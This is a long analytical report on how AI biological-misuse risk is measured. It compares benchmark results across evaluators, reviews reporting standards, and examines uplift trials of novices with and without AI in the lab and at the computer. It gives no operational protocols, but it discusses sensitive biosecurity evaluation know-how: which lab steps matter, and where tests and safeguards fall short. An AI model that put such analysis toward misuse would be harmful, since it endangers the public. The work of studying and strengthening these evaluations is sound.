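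It also objected that the tests largely left out physical obstacles, such as the need for hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had made a similar point six months earlier, when it called for precise threat models and tests close to real conditions.

Evidence too weak to prove danger can arguably still justify precautions. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help. Epoch AI considered this largely justified. It argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Once a model stops failing the tests, its developer loses that reassurance, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Someone who wants proof of harm before restricting a model will find the tests inadequate, but they may be enough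 for someone who wants proof of safety before releasing it, because they can show when that proof is missing.

Another reply is that the physical obstacles may be smaller than sceptics suppose. Epoch AI noted that virologists do not seem to consider a lack of hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. Chan and colleagues, however, conclude from controlled laboratory studies that physical work is a substantial barrier, and a written test cannot settle this disagreement.

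Evaluators could also make the tests harder, as the blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes. The post discusses the argument that a top score in a biology olympiad may show only that a model can repeat information anyone could have looked up. ABC-Bench is harder in this sense, since agents have to produce something that works, but it covers only a few steps. In February 2026 Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation makes many of the tests, still called the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

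Epoch AI was right that a high score does not show that an amateur could build a weapon. By its own argument, though, the tests can rule out dangerous abilities in weak models and compare models. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) can no longer rule out such abilities in the leading open-weight models, but it can still be used to compare models if evaluators run it in the same way.

### Why two evaluators get different scores

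In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now NAAIMES, reported scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for America. The three teams then shared their code and records and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to limits on output length and to the software that extracted the final answers. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

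On a reading test, the model scored 73.3% in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States. The institutes had deliberately used different prompts. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. The scores differed because each team had tested the model in a different configuration, not because any team had made an error. The institutes found it more informative to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies than a single number. They also discussed registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

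These differences are large compared with those between leading models. In Reflection AI's VCT comparison, first and third place were 4.4 points apart, less than the initial 6.5-point gap between Singapore's and the United States' scores for the same model. If different evaluators had tested the leading models, the ranking could have reflected the evaluators' software.

The network has published two more joint exercises. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the one in February 2025 covered cybersecurity as well as languages, and examined whether results changed with the language of the test and how AI graders compared with human ones. The third, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. Its main purpose was to find problems in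 the methods, because agent testing was so new, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). In the fraud and leak tests, two models acted as agents in nine languages, two others judged their behaviour, and people then reviewed the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), which appeared in November, found no later published exercise. None of the three focused on biological misuse, so the evidence about comparability comes from other subjects. There is little reason to expect comparison to be easier in biology, where tests raise the same problems of prompting and scoring, and models also often refuse to answer.

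The network's 2026 guidance says that evaluators comparing models should always score them the same way, but need not use the same prompts and settings. They should keep a prompt fixed to find out whether it suits one model better than another. They may need to prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do, because a poor prompt reveals little about a model's limits. Evaluators then have to put comparable effort into each model, which is harder to define than an identical prompt.

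For a valid comparison, evaluators should therefore hold the following constant, or report how they differed:

- the exact model version, including any compression that makes it cheaper to run;
- the system prompt, reasoning effort, degree of randomness and output limit;
- the tools, the software that turns the model into an agent, and the active safeguards;
- the version of the test and the questions used from it;
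- the time, computing budget and expertise spent on elicitation;
- the grader, the scoring rule and the software that reads the answers;
- the treatment of refusals, timeouts and incomplete answers;
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt;
- the people or models in the baseline, and the resources they had.

Omitting a single detail from a test report can make a comparison worthless. NTI gives the example of a model tested at "high" reasoning effort instead of "max". This setting can change the score, but evaluators do not always report it.

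### Thirteen models under one procedure

Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam shows how a common procedure lets evaluators compare models. The company ran each of SecureBio's biology tests three times on Beam and 12 other open-weight models. It used each developer's recommended sampling settings, the highest available reasoning effort, and the same output limit for every model. It also corrected a problem much like the one the institutes had found in 2024. Some models copied a placeholder dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software miss their choices, so Reflection AI removed the sign from every model's answers before scoring.

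| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text-only part | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

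The expert references are different kinds of figures. The VCT figure is the experts' own accuracy. SecureBio says only that the figures for the molecular biology and human pathogen tests exceed the median expert score, and that the figure for World-Class Biology exceeds the mean.

Because Reflection AI held so much constant, readers can compare the models within each row. Beam was not far ahead of the others on any of these tests, and its release probably added little to what people could already download, at least for the skills tested. The results don't support ranking the models. Beam came first on the human pathogen test, but five models scored between 60% and 61%, too close for a test of 100 questions to separate. Beam came eighth on the molecular biology test and World-Class Biology.

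The scoring rules affected the results even when the procedure was the same. On the DNA design task from ABC-Bench, Beam made 30 attempts. It succeeded in 23, failed in four, refused once and ran out of time twice. Reflection AI excluded the timeouts and reported 23 out of 28, or 82%. Counting the timeouts as failures would have given 77%, and excluding both the timeouts and the refusal would have given 85%. Beam also solved each of the ten design problems at least once in three attempts, so its best-of-three score was 100%. All four figures are correct, but the average success rate is most relevant to a user who can make only one attempt, and the best-of-three score to someone who can recognise a good design among several.

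Similar effects changed Beam's rank among the 13 models. On World-Class Biology, leaving out refusals moved it from eighth to sixth. On the screening task from ABC-Bench, it ranked eleventh by average score (27.9%) and fifth by best of three (51.6%). On the three other tests in the table, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers without recording them separately. A model that often refused would therefore have seemed less knowledgeable than it was, and readers cannot correct for this.

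Another weakness is that the three AI models that graded World-Class Biology and the screening task, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were also among the models tested. If they gave higher scores to answers like their own, the common procedure would have produced the same bias in everyone's results. NAAIMES recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a sample of answers.

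The BioTIER results varied much more than the knowledge scores. Beam behaved as intended on 64.6% of the prompts that models should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer reached 77.1% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, but none of the other ten models exceeded 35.9%. All 13 responded as intended to at least 97% of the harmless prompts, so the models that refused more dangerous requests did so without refusing many harmless ones. The prompts were single questions, however, and did not test whether a persistent user could get past the refusals.

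Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which in its framework means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. The tests support that comparison, but they do not show that open-weight models as a group pose little risk, and the company's baseline will rise with each release. Reflection AI also ran a trial in which ten people without science backgrounds planned a dangerous project with Beam and ten others did so with Kimi K3. Most scored zero, and the company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial does not support that conclusion because it was very small and had no group without AI.

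### What developers should report

Reflection AI's results are useful largely because it described its methods. Many developers publish less. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its first version asks for the following:

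| Part | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and threat model; any results that would establish or exclude a dangerous capability; one sample question with a response |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions; their format and scoring method; how the grading criteria came about and what checks they passed |
| Graders | For people: who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. For an AI grader: the model and any changes to it, the grading process, and whether anyone compared it with people or other AI graders |
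| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test and any adaptations; the techniques used, in sufficient detail |
| Model performance | Representative figures such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under alternative conditions |
| Comparison scores | For a human baseline: who took part and how the developer recruited them, their scores, differences from the AI's test, and how the developer got their best performance. Without one: the reason, and another comparison with an explanation |
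| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have disproved it, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions about near-term performance; the time allowed to interpret results before release; notable disagreements |

Several items guard against specific ways a report can mislead readers. The report must state which safeguards were active because safeguards can hide what a model can do. It must also state which results would count as dangerous, because a developer could otherwise raise the threshold after seeing the score. The item on time matters because companies often test under commercial pressure, and a team with two days to interpret its results is more likely to miss something than one with a month.

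Some of this information could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute similarly holds that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and ways around safeguards.

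STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item by fully describing a poor test. The first version covers only benchmarks, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on trials with people.

### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, started a working group on biological evaluations, with technical advice from SecureBio. Its members work for organisations that develop or run such evaluations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI noted when it announced the group that results from one setting may inform decisions in another, but evaluators in these places have had little technical contact with one another. The group will not test or certify models.

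The first of its four lines of work is comparability. Members will use published evaluations to identify what evaluators must hold constant, what they must report, and which results nobody should compare directly. NTI adds that full reporting can show whether two evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but cannot show that their tests measure the same ability.

The second line of work connects tests to biological risk. The group will match the tested skills to published threat models and separate help for beginners from help that extends what experts can do. This work covers specialised biological models as well as language models. In the third, the group will examine the tests themselves, including whether proxy tasks measure what they should, whether scores are stable across runs and graders, and how capability scores relate to the results of uplift studies. In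 the fourth, it will examine what further evidence a government or company would need before using a result in a decision. For example, a low score can help rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive enough and the evaluators properly elicited the model's ability.

The group plans to publish a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a shared reporting template. The template will have fields for the evaluation's purpose, the system tested, the procedure, results, assumptions, uncertainty, limitations and the decision the results should inform. It overlaps with STREAM, but the group also covers safeguard evaluations and uplift studies.

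In its most unusual planned exercise, members will interpret the same published or hypothetical result and say what they would do about safeguards, deployment and release. The exercise is meant to separate disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about threat models and decision rules. Given a VCT score of 56%, for example, one member might think the score is weak evidence of what people could do in a laboratory, another might assume that likely attackers already have good laboratories, and a third might agree with both but follow a stricter rule for release. They could all recommend different safeguards, and better testing would resolve only the first disagreement.

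Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general, non-operational terms. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, unpublished test questions or biological protocols. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, so nobody may attribute a remark to a person or organisation. NTI does not publish the list of members.

These limits probably make the group possible, since companies and governments in rival countries would be unlikely to send people to a meeting that might expose secrets. But the limits also rule out the method that worked in 2024, when three institutes worked out why their scores differed by exchanging code and reading the model's answers together. If a Chinese and an American evaluator disagree about a model's score on a private biology test, the group can tell them what to report, but it cannot look at the answers to find out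 who made the mistake.

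## Trials of people with and without AI

In the published uplift studies, AI has helped beginners a great deal with biology problems they can solve at a computer. The measured gains in the laboratory are small or uncertain, and researchers disagree about whether a lack of practical skill or bad advice from the AI held the beginners back.

The first studies looked at written plans. In 2024 RAND had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI's 2024 study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On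 a 10-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The models in both studies are long out of date, and neither study could show whether anyone could carry out a plan.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

In December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reported a small laboratory pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They randomly divided ten employees who had never done laboratory work into two groups. Five had the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Over about three days, each volunteer had to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to make a harmless protein.

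Three of the five AI users finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five people in the comparison group. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when volunteers had to grow the modified bacteria and start protein production. Three of the five AI users managed this, as did one of the four people remaining in the comparison group. The risk ratio was 3, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

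Those who failed could try again, and one more person succeeded in each group, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without. However, Romero-Severson and colleagues give the total without AI as three of five, which does not match their own count of the two attempts. The risk ratio over both attempts is 2 if the count is right and 1.3 if the stated total is right. The second attempts are weak evidence because an expert gave brief guidance to volunteers in either group who got stuck.

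The pilot was more informative about how people use AI. In early runs, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but some volunteers found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on detailed observation rather than statistical significance, because people and settings vary too much. Observation can show how a model helps or misleads people. But applying a rule that takes effect when a model doubles beginners' success requires an estimate of the effect, and a study of ten people cannot provide a useful one.

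### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial to date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners, 77 to a group with language models and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

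The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and switch between them. The models ran without safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before anyone learned which group they were in.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three represent the essential steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and an inventory of materials to choose from that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

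Hong and colleagues registered their main outcomes before the trial. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, and the secondary outcomes were success at each task except measuring liquids.

| Pre-registered outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
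| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without, so the primary result is fragile. If two more AI users had finished, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79.

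Before the results, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. The trial is good evidence against the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. It does not rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25 between the success rates, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

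A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that the result was still very informative because it surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also measured how often beginners succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. Both points are fair, but the baseline will be useful for longer because it will help people interpret later trials even after the models in this one are obsolete.

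Cell culture is the task where AI most likely helped. The difference in the table just missed the trial's threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who completed at least nine-tenths of the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the group without AI, a larger difference that passed the threshold (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which makes the threshold easier to reach, and did not adjust for testing four separate tasks. If AI had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be nearly one in five. Leaving out people who missed sessions can also make the two groups less alike. But the AI group also needed fewer attempts at cell culture and succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers had specified the comparison of times before they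 knew who was in which group. Together, these results suggest a modest real benefit.

### What the later analyses add

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcomes. Their statistical model estimated each task's difficulty and each participant's skill, and used evidence from each task to help estimate the effect of AI on the others. The model estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and about an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

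The same statistical model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although slightly fewer AI users had completed it. The model drew on results from all five tasks, and AI users did better on four of them, which raised the estimate. Pooling results this way makes sense if AI helps with laboratory tasks in broadly similar ways, but less so if the AI models gave good instructions for growing cells and bad advice about assembling DNA, because an average would then describe neither task well.

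Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and checked how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the steps, all but the last step of DNA assembly. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who gets further in a task also counts at every earlier step. In a model of people's progress through each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Most likely, AI helped more people get started and get further, but did not reliably help them finish within eight weeks.

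The trial could overstate or understate what a beginner might do elsewhere. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and presented the work as separate tasks, so even someone who completed every task had not shown that they could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. According to the METR article, other companies may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

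### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Some evidence supports the view that a lack of tacit knowledge held the beginners back. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This suggests that they gained more from watching someone do the work than from reading about it.

The DNA assembly task at first seemed to support the same conclusion. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task, and Hong and colleagues judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 produced the correct DNA, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to use but failed at the lab work.

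In a reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez and colleagues used participants' notebooks to check which pieces of DNA they had put together. Many had requested several pieces, and the original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part of the task may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

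People choose the pieces by comparing sequences on a screen, a task where a language model might be expected to help most. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 ended with a plan that would have failed however well they carried it out, and only 17 had a workable plan. The claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier to DNA assembly therefore no longer has much support.

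Some of the 31 would probably have failed at the bench even with better advice. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so their 41% success rate may be too high for the rest. If that rate did apply to all 60, about 25 people would have succeeded, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The risk ratio for this task would then have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This estimate is generous and covers only one task in the sequence.

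To tell whether the models caused the wrong choices, researchers would also need the same count for the internet group, in which 14 of 76 people succeeded. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but that both groups requested the right ones at similar rates. But that comparison used the original coding, so it may have hidden a difference in either direction.

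The cell culture results are another reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. Students usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy, so many biologists would expect an unsupervised beginner to struggle. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed a rate of 53% when they planned the size of the trial. Eight weeks of unlimited attempts and online videos were evidently enough for many participants to learn the skill.

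Besides manual skill, tacit knowledge can include knowing how to adapt instructions to a particular laboratory. Instructions written in one laboratory often need adjusting for the equipment, materials and even the water in another, and a newcomer may not know which differences matter. The imaginary red button at Los Alamos is an example of advice that did not match the equipment in the room. Active Site's trial tested this kind of knowledge only in part, because specialists had already set up and stocked the participants' laboratory.

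The dispute matters for forecasts because a more accurate chatbot could quickly raise beginners' success rate if they fail mainly because they follow bad advice, but will add little if they fail mainly because they lack manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts, which beginners tend to write, much worse than 2026 models did, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Their evidence makes this plausible, but only a new lab trial can show how many beginners would succeed with the better advice.

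### Beginners at a computer

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published a study with SecureBio in February 2026, the same month as Active Site's results. AI appeared far more helpful in this study. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the DNA and robot-programming tasks of ABC-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores on four of the sets from experts who worked without AI, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three.

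Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on the long design and coding tasks, usually doing one task each, either with or without AI. Comparing each person in the first group with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability, but ten people are too few to represent beginners in general. Some participants also had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, which an ordinary beginner would lack.

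Other features of the study may have raised or lowered the result. Participants knew whether they had AI, and some may have expected to do better with it. A few found the questions from two public tests online. For a difficult virology design problem, the researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the underlying method. This probably reduced the measured gain, because a model could have helped participants find that paper.

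A ratio of 4.16 is also a poor measure of how good the answers were. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. That was higher than the experts' 22%, but the beginners still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong. Someone who relied on those answers in a laboratory would often make mistakes.

Models working alone often did better than the beginners who were using them. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% on the virology test for the latest models, but most of these were not available to participants. A fairer comparison is with o3, which many participants could use and which scored 43.8% in 2025. The beginners scored only about two-thirds as high. They must sometimes have failed to ask the model properly, or have replaced a correct answer with their own.

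Participants' survey answers suggest that safeguards did not cause this loss. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to both peaceful and harmful uses, even though the models had safeguards. However, the survey did not test the safeguards themselves, and the problems were test questions rather than open requests for help with a weapon.

### Why the two settings give different results

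Participants in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site had models of the same generation (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4), and both comparison groups had the internet without AI. Differences in model quality therefore cannot explain most of the gap between a fourfold gain on computer tasks and no detectable gain in finishing the laboratory sequence.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured success. Accuracy is an average over many answers, so it rises whenever AI helps with some of them. The main laboratory outcome required success at all three core tasks, so help with one didn't change the result if the person failed another. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step results fit this explanation, since the AI group was ahead at almost every stage except completion.

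The people who finish a long sequence of tasks may be the ones who need AI least. If success at each of the three tasks had been unrelated to success at the others, only about 1% of the internet group would have completed them all. The actual figure was 6.6%, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. Participants who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture. AI could help many weaker participants advance a few steps without increasing the number who finish.

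The beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study were given questions written by specialists, and could give a question to a model and submit its answer without understanding either. Participants in the laboratory had to work out for themselves what to ask, and might not find out until days later that the model's answer was wrong.

Hong and colleagues saw signs of this difficulty in how people used the models. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but people who used the models more did not succeed at cell culture significantly more often. Heavier use may still have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Between the second and the eighth week, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them. People in the internet group, who never had to act on the models' advice, became more convinced that AI would have helped.

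Test designers can close part of the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, because these are part of everyday laboratory work. Existing benchmarks often use images selected for scientific papers. A good score would show that a model can interpret a messy result, but not that a beginner would know to ask about it or carry out the suggested correction properly.

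### Developers' trials and newer models

AI developers also run uplift studies, usually before releasing a model and on written tasks. Anthropic ran extended trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 and found that access to the models notably improved their plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies involved only eight to ten people. Small trials without a proper baseline still appear, such as Reflection AI's trial of Beam.

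Anthropic has also tested people with more training. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document released with the model in 2025, it reported that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. The biologists wrote protocols but did not carry them out. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with the internet alone, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable.

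These results suggest that AI helps specialists, as well as beginners, with written tasks. The two figures can't be read as a trend because the tasks and scoring differed. Both also come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Like the early planning studies, these tests did not measure performance at the bench. No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI there, even though trained biologists could ask better questions than beginners and would recognise more of the bad answers.

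No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026, so the evidence about hands-on work comes from o1 and from models available in the summer of 2025. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only late in the trial, with Opus 4.1 arriving four days before it ended. The trial therefore did not test what either model would have contributed if participants had had it from the start.

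Staffing as well as cost contributes to the delay. According to the METR article, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology problems. The trial also required the full attention of four people for more than a year, and the article's author considers skilled staff harder to find than money. He proposes running a laboratory trial about twice a year, with several models available to participants, and using benchmarks to check individual model releases in between. Letting participants use one more model costs little, but finding out which model helped them would require another group of participants.

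This schedule assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak, so it does not suit open-weight models. For other models, the METR author thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

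## One trial protocol for several sites

The Active Site trial's main result was compatible with AI either halving or doubling beginners' chance of completing the core tasks. A clearer answer would require several times as many participants, too many for one laboratory to supervise easily. Several laboratories could share the work if they all followed one protocol, the document that sets out in advance whom to recruit, what participants will do and how to judge success. Without a shared protocol, nobody could tell whether differences between sites' results came from the AI, the participants or the scoring.

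### How many participants it takes

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial to have 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Only 6.6% of the internet group, which worked without AI, completed it. The researchers had expected 58.5% of that group to succeed at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, but the actual rates were 18.4% and 11.8%. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the sequence.

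A new trial could plan from the observed 6.6%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. For a test at the 5% level for a difference in either direction, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial needs about 318 people in each group, or 636 in all. That is about four times as many as Active Site enrolled, and at Active Site's cost per participant, the trial would cost about $8 million.

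A trial of this size would be useful even if it found no effect. If AI made no difference, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4 percentage points, which is usually small enough to rule out a doubling. Active Site's interval was much wider and could not rule one out.

Other choices also change the required group size. Testing only for improvement, as Hong and colleagues did, would reduce it to about 250, but the trial could not show that AI makes beginners worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the group size to about 540. The same paper estimates that finding out whether AI helps one kind of person more than another takes roughly four times as many people as measuring the overall effect. A trial with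 318 per group could therefore miss a large difference in AI's effect between, say, biology students and everyone else.

With 40 people at each site, 636 participants would fill 16 sites. Giving AI to everyone at half the sites and to nobody at the others would require more participants, because people at the same site tend to have similar results. They share equipment, staff and a local pool of recruits. The intra-site correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. If researchers randomise whole sites with m people each, the number of participants they need is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 40 people per site and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. The trial would then need about 940 people per group, or 47 sites in total.

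Recruiting more people at each site would barely help. With a correlation of 0.05, even a site with thousands of participants would provide no more information than 20 unrelated people. If researchers instead randomise individuals within each site, a well-run laboratory raises success in both groups, so its advantage cancels out when they are compared.

The main reason to randomise whole sites is to stop participants with AI from passing on what they learn to those without it. The guidelines suggest doing so where such spillover is likely. In a laboratory, researchers can prevent most of it more cheaply by keeping the groups apart, as Active Site did with separate rooms.

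### What every site has to do the same way

The threat model comes first because the other choices depend on it. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, give the example of an unskilled person working alone with few resources. For that threat model, a trial might record whether participants finish a task in a limited time with imperfect materials. If the attacker needed a certain amount of a product, the trial should instead measure how much of a harmless substitute participants make. A null result would apply only to the route tested, and AI could still help with other routes.

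Romero-Severson and colleagues also list five properties of a good task, in order of importance: safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective. A safe task uses no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake can create a hazard. As a further precaution, Active Site chose unrelated, harmless materials for its tasks so that the products would not combine into anything dangerous.

A resolving task is one that very few people can finish without AI. If most of the comparison group succeeds, there is little room for AI to improve the result. But a low success rate without AI helps only when AI has a large effect. If 1% succeed without AI, a trial with roughly 40 people per group could detect a rise to 20%, but detecting a rise to 2% would take more than 2,300 per group. The pilot's task turned out to be too easy, although volunteers had some expert help. Romero-Severson and colleagues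 thought it would take an immense effort to find a task that was both resolving and representative, and suggested making a realistic task harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. A time limit seems the best of these because an attacker may well face one, whereas few attackers have to deal with deliberately mislabelled samples.

Representative tasks resemble work that someone in the threat model would have to do, with equipment that person could plausibly get. In a segmented task, people who fail one part can still attempt the next. The Active Site trial was only partly segmented, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so its figures for virus production partly reflect success at cell culture. When participants fail one part, a joint trial could give them a ready-made starting point for the next and record that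 they had not completed the sequence themselves.

Objective outcomes depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement. Even when an instrument takes the measurement, the definition of success matters, as the pilot shows. According to its table of individual results, one person in each group completed every step without the final measurement detecting the intended protein. Over both attempts, the risk ratio is 1.3 if completing the steps counts as success and 1.5 if the protein must also be detected.

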